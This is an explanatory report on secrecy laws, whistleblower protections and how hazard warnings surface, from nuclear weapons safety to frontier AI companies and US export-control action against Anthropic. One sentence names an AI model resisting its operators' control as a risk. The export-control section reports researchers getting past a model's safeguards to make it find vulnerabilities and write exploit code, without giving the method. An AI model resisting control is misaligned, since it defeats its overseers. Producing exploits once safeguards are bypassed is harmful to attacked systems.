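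David McBride, an Australian military lawyer, was sentenced in 2024 to five years and eight months in prison for giving documents to the public broadcaster ABC, which used them in 2017 to report possible unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. In 2020, an official inquiry found credible information about 39 such killings. McBride pleaded guilty in 2023 after the judge refused to let him argue that his duty as an officer included serving the public interest. Australian law gives journalists a defence if they reasonably believe that publishing a secret is in the public interest, but it gives officials no comparable defence.

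Since 2001, Canada has offered a public-interest defence to people permanently bound to secrecy, who mainly work in intelligence. They must have acted to reveal a crime that someone committed, or was about to commit, while purportedly doing government work. They must also have reported it inside the government and then to an independent review body, and had no response within a reasonable time. The reporting requirement does not apply if they had to speak out at once to prevent death or serious injury. A judge weighs the public interest only if the defendant meets these conditions. The missile engineer would probably fail the requirement to reveal a crime, because a propellant can break down without anyone committing one. No defendant appears to have won a case with this defence.

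Germany's protections for reporters grew out of a warning about its own army. In October 1962 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that a NATO exercise had exposed how poorly prepared West German forces were for a Soviet attack. Police occupied the magazine's offices and arrested several of its journalists on suspicion of treason. The publisher, Rudolf Augstein, spent 103 days in jail. Defense Minister Franz Josef Strauss lost his post after public protests and the revelation that he had misled parliament about his role. In 1965 a court refused to put Augstein on trial.

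In 2007 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that police had violated press freedom by searching the magazine *Cicero* mainly to find out who had leaked a secret police file it quoted. A 2012 law made clear that journalists do not become accomplices to a leak merely by receiving or publishing the material. Under German law, facts that violate the democratic constitutional order are also not state secrets. These rules help reporters more than sources, and treason law still applies to both. In 2015 federal prosecutors opened a treason investigation into two bloggers at Netzpolitik.org for publishing plans for internet surveillance, then dropped it amid an outcry.

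### European courts and international principles

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law on subjects such as product safety, the environment and nuclear safety. It also protects them if they go public because they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger. But it doesn't change national rules on classified information. The directive therefore protects a chemist who reports a fire risk at a fertilizer plant, but may not protect one who reports the same risk at a secret munitions plant.

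The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. It is separate from the EU, and its rulings also bind the UK. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), it ruled for an official who was fired for leaking letters that showed political pressure on prosecutors. The judges weighed whether he had another effective way to report the problem, how much the public needed the information, whether it was authentic, what damage the leak did, why he acted and how severe the penalty was.

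The court applied the same test to intelligence secrets in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013). Constantin Bucur, who worked for Romania's domestic intelligence service, had noticed apparently illegal wiretaps on politicians and journalists. His superiors rebuked him when he reported them, so he played recordings at a press conference, and a Romanian court gave him a suspended sentence. The European court found that he had no effective official channel and that the public interest outweighed any damage to the service. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it protected an accounting firm's employee who had leaked clients' tax documents, even though the documents revealed no crime. That ruling matters for warnings about hazards because the hazards are often lawful.

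The Tshwane Principles are the fullest statement of what reformers want. Twenty-two organizations published them in June 2013, a week after the first article based on Snowden's files. Under the principles, officials who reveal wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety, should be safe from punishment if they tried an official channel first or had good reason not to. Other officials who disclose secrets should be able to argue that the public interest outweighed the harm, and governments should not punish journalists for publishing secrets. The principles are not binding, although the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly endorsed them.

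| Country | Public-interest defence | Prior restraint | Protection of sources | Official channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Very rare | No right to refuse a federal grand jury; Justice Department rules can change | Inspectors general and congressional committees |
| United Kingdom | None | Judges can order it, even in secret | A 1981 law, with an exception for national security | Managers, a staff counselor and the commissioner who oversees surveillance |
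| Australia | For journalists only | Judges can order it | Laws that let judges override a reporter's promise | Inspector-general for the intelligence agencies |
| Canada | For some officials who reveal crimes | Judges can order it | A 2017 law that makes sources a last resort | An independent review agency |
| Germany | No general defence, but unconstitutional acts are not state secrets | The constitution bans censorship | Strong limits on searches of newsrooms | A parliamentary panel that intelligence staff can approach directly |

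### Have better laws brought earlier warnings?

No study appears to have compared how quickly dangers come to light under different secrecy laws, and such a study would be hard to do because each country has only a handful of known cases.

The Snowden disclosures allow a rough comparison. They revealed that British, Canadian, Australian and German agencies had worked closely with the NSA, in some cases on mass surveillance. By then Canada had had a public interest defence for twelve years, and Germany had protected its newsrooms for longer. Yet the public in both countries learned most of this from Snowden, who had no such protection in the United States. This is weak evidence against those laws, since Canada's defence covers only the disclosure of crimes and Germany's protections mainly help reporters. But it suggests that modest legal improvements are not enough to make insiders come forward.

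A favorable ruling can also come too late to encourage employees to speak out. Bucur held his press conference in 1996 and won in the European court in 2013, and an employee is unlikely to risk prison for the chance of winning 17 years later.

The Open Rights Group's *Response to Home Office Legislation to Counter State Threats Consultation* argues that many British prosecutions have failed even without a public-interest defence, because the accused had plainly acted in the public interest. Ponting's acquittal fits that claim. But juries convicted Shayler and, in 2007, both men accused over the memo the *Daily Mirror* reported, so a potential whistleblower cannot predict whether a jury would acquit them.

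There is better evidence that rules on prior restraint affect when a story comes out, because in those cases reporters already have it. Publishers got around British restrictions on both *Spycatcher* and the Snowden files by working from the United States. The Afghan case is a clearer example, because British journalists knew about the leak in 2023 and could not report it for almost two years. An American judge would probably have let them publish, since the ministry could show only a "real risk" of killings, not the near-certain, immediate harm that American courts require. Both the Afghans on the list and the Taliban would then have learned of the leak in 2023.

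## Can a warning succeed inside a secret program?

An American with a security clearance who finds a danger in a secret program may lawfully report it, but only to people cleared to hear about it. Since 1998, Congress and the White House have set up official channels for such reports and promised to protect the people who use them. In one of the best-documented cases, which began before those promises existed, engineers at a nuclear weapons laboratory spent more than fifteen years trying to get weapons they considered unsafe off American bombers. They fully succeeded only after senators and a newspaper took an interest.

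### Who decides what is urgent

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects many federal employees but excludes those who work in intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees and contractors a separate route to Congress. Someone with an "urgent concern" first takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first notify the agency head and get instructions for doing so securely.

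An urgent concern can be "a serious or flagrant problem" or a violation of law, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so a warning about a hazard could be dismissed as one. For example, if an engineer thinks a risk is too high, a lawyer could say that she disagrees with her agency's policy decision to accept it.

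The inspector general first decides whether a complaint is urgent and credible, but in 2019 other officials overrode that decision. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found a complaint about a phone call between Donald Trump and Ukraine's president both urgent and credible. Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern because the call was not an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. Atkinson told the committees only that a complaint existed. That was enough for them to demand it, and they received it within weeks. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

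A later complaint took much longer to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed one about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Her office called it baseless, and the acting inspector general did not find the allegation against her credible. The employee could still go to Congress, but needed instructions from Gabbard's own office. Officials argued for months about how to share a highly classified document, and congressional leaders did not see even a redacted copy until February 2026.

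### What the protection covers

The 1998 act created a route to Congress but did not explicitly forbid retaliation against people who used it. Barack Obama banned such retaliation in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress put much of the directive into law in 2014. Congress acted again in early 2018 to close gaps in the protection of contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018). The law now protects reports of lawbreaking, gross waste and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so a report about a hazard can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. But it protects only reports to certain people, mainly managers, inspectors general and the intelligence committees. An employee who takes the same secret to a reporter, a university scientist or the mayor of a town at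 risk has no protection.

Only the executive branch enforces protections against retaliation. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the agency responsible, and can then ask the intelligence agencies' inspector general for an outside review. The reviewers can recommend a remedy, but the agency head decides whether to provide it. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* argues that protections without independent enforcement are "toothless", and notes that the law offers no explicit remedy when someone exposes a whistleblower's identity.

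Withdrawing a person's clearance is often the most effective form of retaliation, because the employee can't do classified work without one. The 2014 law forbids agencies to do this as punishment for a protected report. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Judges have generally followed this rule since, so the employee has to persuade officials in the same system as the people they are accusing.

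Little is known about how complaints turn out. In 2018, reporters obtained an unpublished inspector general's review of 190 retaliation claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in one case, after 742 days. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 189 claims had merit. They also cannot count the warnings that managers quietly acted on, because those would leave no complaint to study.

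### Watchdogs since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email. One was the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office would handle a complaint from the engineer with the unstable missile propellant. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general, because he could give proper notice and fire them again.

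The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had examined the NSA's phone records program after Edward Snowden's leak, lost its Democratic members the same month. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused a request to resign within two days and then received termination notices, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they sued, alleging that their removal was meant to deny the board a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public.

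The case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone record searches in 2009. In May 2025, he ordered the two men reinstated. If a president could remove members at will, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in Newsday). The White House replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his authority. On July 1, an appeals court suspended Walton's order, which let Trump keep the members out while the case continued (The Washington Times, 2025). The appeal was still pending that September, when Senator Ron Wyden and eleven other members of Congress filed a brief supporting the board members (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025).

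The board's inquiry after the Snowden leak also prompted the government to declassify more than 100 facts, according to its former chairman, as Lawfare notes. An employee with a warning could still write to the intelligence committees, but would have fewer independent officials to turn to, and those who remained would know that the president could fire them.

### Bob Peurifoy and the bombs on alert

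In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through its normal arming sequence on the way down, but a switch set to "safe" kept it from exploding. The National Security Archive has published the accident reports. In 1968, after two more crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland, the Pentagon set a new standard requiring that the chance of an accident causing a nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million.

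Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, tested components by burning and crushing them. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes how a circuit board, normally an insulator, could conduct electricity once charred. So nobody could predict whether current would reach the detonators of a bomb in a burning aircraft.

By 1972 Sandia had a remedy. Its designers put two switches, called strong links, between the detonators and any source of power. One closes only on a specific coded signal from the crew, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight to a target. A part beside them, called a weak link, fails early in a fire and leaves the bomb unable to arm.

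Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and soon concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes what followed in detail. William Stevens led Sandia's nuclear safety work and was Peurifoy's ally, so he may describe their opponents unfairly.

Peurifoy first met resistance in his own laboratory. When Sandia's senior managers heard his proposal in February 1974, some were indifferent and others opposed it. Two vice presidents argued that refitting old bombs would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, and that it would take resources from new research. Peurifoy's boss, Glenn Fowler, appealed to the Atomic Energy Commission that April without success.

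In November 1974 Fowler put the warning in a letter. He asked the government to refit or retire seven types of weapon over the next decade and to tell the defense secretary about the risk. Until then, he wanted the weapons kept on alert only for missions that were absolutely necessary.

Officials responded mostly by ordering more studies. Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, came to see an exhibit of burned weapon parts. By Stevens's account, he and a general reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason". Sandia's engineers kept giving the briefing anyway. About 800 people from outside the laboratory had heard it by 1985, including secretaries of the military services, and by 1990 the total audience was about 5,000.

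Despite the secrecy, the warning had reached people with the power to act on it. But secrecy had weakened the evidence behind it. Schlosser writes that the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about weapon accidents. Secrecy also prevented voters and reporters from asking the 800 what they had done about the warning.

Peurifoy had more success with new weapons, because they needed his signature and he refused to sign off on any that lacked the new safety devices. The first bomb with strong and weak links entered service in 1977. In 1985, a presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had identified ways to improve safety in 1973 but had not begun modifying older weapons until 1984.

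The last dispute was about the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that fully fueled bombers carried on alert. In September 1980 a loaded B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the council that oversees nuclear weapons to hear his concerns and got no reply. A year later Sandia's president signed a letter of concern, which also went unanswered. He had softened it and sent it to a lower official than the draft had named, to stay on good terms with the Energy Department.

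In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy, he asked whether Energy Secretary James Watkins knew about the problem and said he would raise it with him. Watkins had it included in a report to President George H. W. Bush. In May 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told senators that the missile should come off alert bombers. The Air Force insisted that the missile was "a safe weapon system", according to a *Washington Post* story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June and made the ban permanent in December. Stevens credited commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system really worked, and luck, "plus a leak to the media".

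Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the safety of nuclear weapons. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious issues "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. They attributed this partly to the makeup of the two existing review groups. The service that would use a weapon always chaired both groups, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service, so their careers depended on it.

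Drell's panel wanted "red teams" that would look for flaws in each weapon and could take unresolved disputes to the defense and energy secretaries. No member could belong to the team developing that weapon. The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that in a dispute officials would have to show that a weapon was safe rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

The panel put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section, but what it published was quite specific, and readers could follow the argument without learning how to build a warhead. The public part named the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads sit close to a rocket motor with propellant that can detonate. Those warheads also lack the less sensitive explosive that Sandia and others recommended.

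The military's position had some merit. Drell's panel confirmed that no accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion, and that none had scattered plutonium since 1968. The safer explosive also has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier or weaker. The Navy kept the Trident warhead as it was. The end of the Cold War helped Peurifoy too, because giving up a missile on alert mattered less in 1990 than it would have in 1975. Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991, so without Glenn and the *Post* the SRAM-A might have stayed on alert only another fifteen months. By 1995 weapon retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

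Peurifoy told Schlosser that he wished he had been braver. But if he had gone to the press in 1975, he would probably have lost his clearance, and with it the power to refuse unsafe new bombs. Few people who discover a hazard have such power, and his may have prevented more harm than the campaign against the SRAM-A did.

### What protects AI company staff

Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, and the usual obstacle to speaking out is a contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes such agreements as a deterrent to people who want to approach the government or Congress. Another obstacle is that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal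 conduct, and building a dangerous AI model may be legal.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that train the largest AI models from punishing or contractually silencing an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to a manager with authority over them, a colleague with authority to investigate, California's attorney general or a federal authority, but not to the press.

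The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect staff throughout the industry who tell federal agencies or any member of Congress about security flaws or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger, even a lawful one. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated that June, concerned intimate images.

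Suppose a safety tester at a California company finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If nothing about the test is secret, SB 53 protects her when she tells her manager or the attorney general. The federal bill would also protect her if she told her senator.

Now suppose the company ran the test for a federal agency, using secret data on pathogens, and the agency classified the result. California cannot authorize anyone to reveal a federal secret, so the employee could be committing a crime if she told the state attorney general. SB 53 would still prohibit the company from firing her for telling a cleared federal official. But the law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so it might not protect her if the danger came from the agency's use of the model.

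The federal bill would help only a little here, because a ban on employment discrimination does not give anyone permission to share secrets. She could tell members of Congress only through channels approved for classified information. If the company retaliated and she sued, the government could claim the state secrets privilege over the test result, and she might be unable to prove the danger was real.

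The agency could also suspend her clearance. The company could then remove her from the project without punishing her, since she could no longer lawfully do the work. SB 53 and the federal bill restrict what employers do, and the agency is not her employer. Her rights would depend on which agency had signed the contract. If it is an intelligence agency, the laws of 2014 and 2018 forbid retaliation, but she could appeal only within the executive branch. Separate laws protect contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but they exclude work for intelligence agencies.

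A president can put the same pressure on a whole company. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had publicly contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. An AI company that depended on secret government work would have a strong reason to discourage its staff from embarrassing the agency that paid for that work.

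## Which laws could put frontier AI under secrecy without nationalization?

Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of what AI companies know. If a company builds a model with its own money and its testers find a danger in it, officials cannot classify the testers' report this way. Nationalizing the company would remove this limit, because the government would then own the report.

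But the government can get around the limit without owning anything. Contracts bring private work under the classification rules, and several older laws restrict information that no agency has ever owned. Congress wrote those laws with bombs, ciphers and military supplies in mind. In 2026 officials used one of them against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which took two AI models offline worldwide. They also threatened to use another against the company.

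### Secrecy by contract

A company that wants secret government work needs a facility clearance, which is approval for the company to hold classified information. An agency has to sponsor the application, the company's top managers need personal clearances, and investigators look for foreign owners who could influence the business. Each classified contract comes with instructions on what is secret, much like an agency's classification guide.

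Research the company funds itself normally stays outside this system. But under the Pentagon's industrial security rules, it can become classified if it incorporates secrets the company received from the government, or if the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. This boundary is hard to keep clear when the same people also do classified work. For example, a tester might study secret data on pathogens for an agency, then write a commercial safety report on the same subject. She may need a government reviewer to tell her which parts of the report she can publish.

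Companies can also work with federal laboratories under cooperative research agreements. A laboratory may withhold the results from Freedom of Information Act requesters for up to five years if they resemble trade secrets or confidential business information. The company can still publish the results unless its agreement forbids it.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Software in the version for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but the company cannot see the scores. The engineers who built Claude would depend on its users to tell them if it began making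 dangerous mistakes in secret work.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued in June, gave the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI from theft. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, run joint exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and help vet staff. Vetting alone does not bind anyone to secrecy, but employees who want to read classified intelligence must sign the same nondisclosure agreement as officials.

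Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless an agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle, but under this policy a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would also need approval before it fixed or withdrew the military version. Outsiders cannot read all the terms, because Trump also ordered a classified annex.

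Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already shown that a supplier can suffer for disagreeing in public. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and discussed the risks of autonomous weapons in a published essay and a newspaper interview.

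On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. Amodei publicly refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

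In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had backed away from most of its security argument and was left claiming that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the Pentagon had also labeled the company a supply chain risk under a different law, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in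 November that the court would agree to do so.

Amodei had told the public what his company's model could not safely do, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from many of its customers. The measures made no information secret, but Lin found that they had chilled speech. A competitor with a large Pentagon contract and the same doubts might raise them only in private.

### Nuclear knowledge in a model

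Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, even in private hands. It covers weapon design, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. In 2001, the Energy Department used the act to classify parts of a method the Australian company Silex Systems had developed for enriching uranium with lasers. This appears to be the only known case in which the department has classified privately generated information under the act. Silex wanted to sell its technology in the United States, so it had reason to cooperate, and no judge had to decide whether the order was constitutional.

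Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that the Atomic Energy Act may well apply to AI. A model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it only combined facts from public sources. They think what counts as secret may depend on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can try to extract the nuclear information, and the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data. No court has ruled on either idea.

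If a tester got such an answer out of a model, her transcript might be secret from the moment the model generated it. Showing it to an outside physicist could be a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, if she had reason to believe that this would harm the United States. She might not know whether the answer was correct, because the people who can check it have clearances and may not be free to tell her. She could probably announce that the model had answered detailed questions about bomb design, but readers would have to take her word for it, much as they would have had to take Howard Morland's if *The Progressive* had printed his conclusions without the physics.

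Warning the public could also increase a company's own legal risk. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article could cause it. Prosecutors could more easily argue the same about a company that had already published warnings about its models' nuclear abilities. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They also think the Atomic Energy Act might override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, which would weaken any state rule requiring companies to disclose those risks.

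The act does not cover viruses, cyberattacks or a model that resists its operators' control. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether Congress could pass a similar law to classify dangerous AI research. They expect courts to treat such a law as a prior restraint and apply the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. A paper on a more efficient way to train models might help someone build a dangerous system in three years, but few judges would consider that harm immediate.

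### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Anyone who breaks the order can be sentenced to two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but the office can renew it as often as an agency asks. More than 6,000 orders are in force, most of them apparently on inventions the government helped pay for. In a typical year, the office issues a few dozen new orders to people who had no government funding.

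George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 after applying for a patent on a data encryption device. The order forbade him to discuss the device with anyone who did not already know about it. His chancellor protested, reporters covered the story, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. A similar order on a voice scrambler, which four private inventors had developed with their own money, lasted about six months.

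An inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and sue for compensation, but judges have little role in reviewing the secrecy order itself. Davida got his order lifted because his university supported him and he could show that the government was interfering with academic work, advantages that an employee of a defense contractor would not have.

The act matters less for AI than the number of orders suggests, because it covers only inventions for which someone has sought a patent. AI companies often keep their best training methods as trade secrets, and a tester who finds a hazard is unlikely to want a patent on it. The government might use the act to hide a clever way to control or break into a model if the inventor had applied for a patent before publishing.

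### The directive of June 12, 2026

Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, the law also treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rule can keep unlicensed members of a team from seeing some of its work, much as a classified compartment does.

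The regulations generally exempt published information. An engineer might therefore need a license to explain an unpublished flaw to a Canadian colleague in the next office but not to post the explanation on the internet, though her employer might object to the post.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the order, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The‌ requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

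Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so that evening it turned off both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Lutnick did mention a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not explain how.

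These events began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and their report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to find a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that all of them could reproduce the exploit.

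David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, took a much graver view. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Outsiders could not settle the argument that weekend because they had neither the Amazon report nor the government's evidence. Officials had some reason for discretion, since publishing a working method would have shown attackers how to use it. But they could have said what kind of task the model had performed, as Anthropic did.

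Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a license. Commerce had used such letters mainly to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not have to publish them or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objects that the practice leaves the public uninformed about the threat.

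The legal basis for treating access to Fable as an export was doubtful. Commerce had told companies for years that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology.

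Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible and thought the weights were the easiest thing to control under the existing rules. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected the company's foreign staff and almost none of its users.

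On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and his criteria for lifting the order (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the law requires before officials control a new technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that an "is informed" letter did not need formal approval from other departments (S&P Global (2026)).

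Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court, but a judge can still consider claims that an agency exceeded its powers or that an order violates the Constitution. Legion dropped the case once access returned, before the judge ruled.

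Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos on June 26, allowing access for approved partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. It withdrew the whole order on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, points out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

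The order closed some warning channels, though it did not forbid Anthropic from talking and the public heard about it within hours. Rozenshtein noted that shutting out foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its staff would have needed a license to continue.

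Hundreds of millions of people could see that Fable had disappeared. If Lutnick had sent the same letter a month earlier, about a model nobody outside Anthropic had used, the public would have had nothing to notice. Anthropic could still have announced the letter, as the chipmaker Nvidia did in 2022 when it told investors about a letter restricting its sales to China. But Nvidia had to explain a loss of revenue to its shareholders. A company waiting for permission to launch a new model would have good reason to keep quiet, to avoid annoying the department that decides.

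### Is a license to publish code constitutional?

The main precedent against licensing code is a lawsuit over an encryption program. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote the program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers read. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge agreed that source code is speech.

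In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein, holding that the licensing rules, which the Commerce Department had by then taken over, were a prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, they faced no firm deadline, and applicants could not get proper court review.

The same court soon withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the panel's decision is not binding. Another appeals court agreed that year that the First Amendment protects source code. But *Petition and Appendix* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to settle when that protection applies, argues that lower courts still disagree.

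Lutnick's letter had the flaws that the *Bernstein* panel criticized, including the lack of a deadline. But Bernstein was an academic who wanted to publish his own ideas, while Anthropic was selling access to a product. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which people cannot read the way they can read a program. If they are right, a researcher who writes up a flaw in a model has much stronger protection than a company that wants to release the model so that outsiders can look for flaws.

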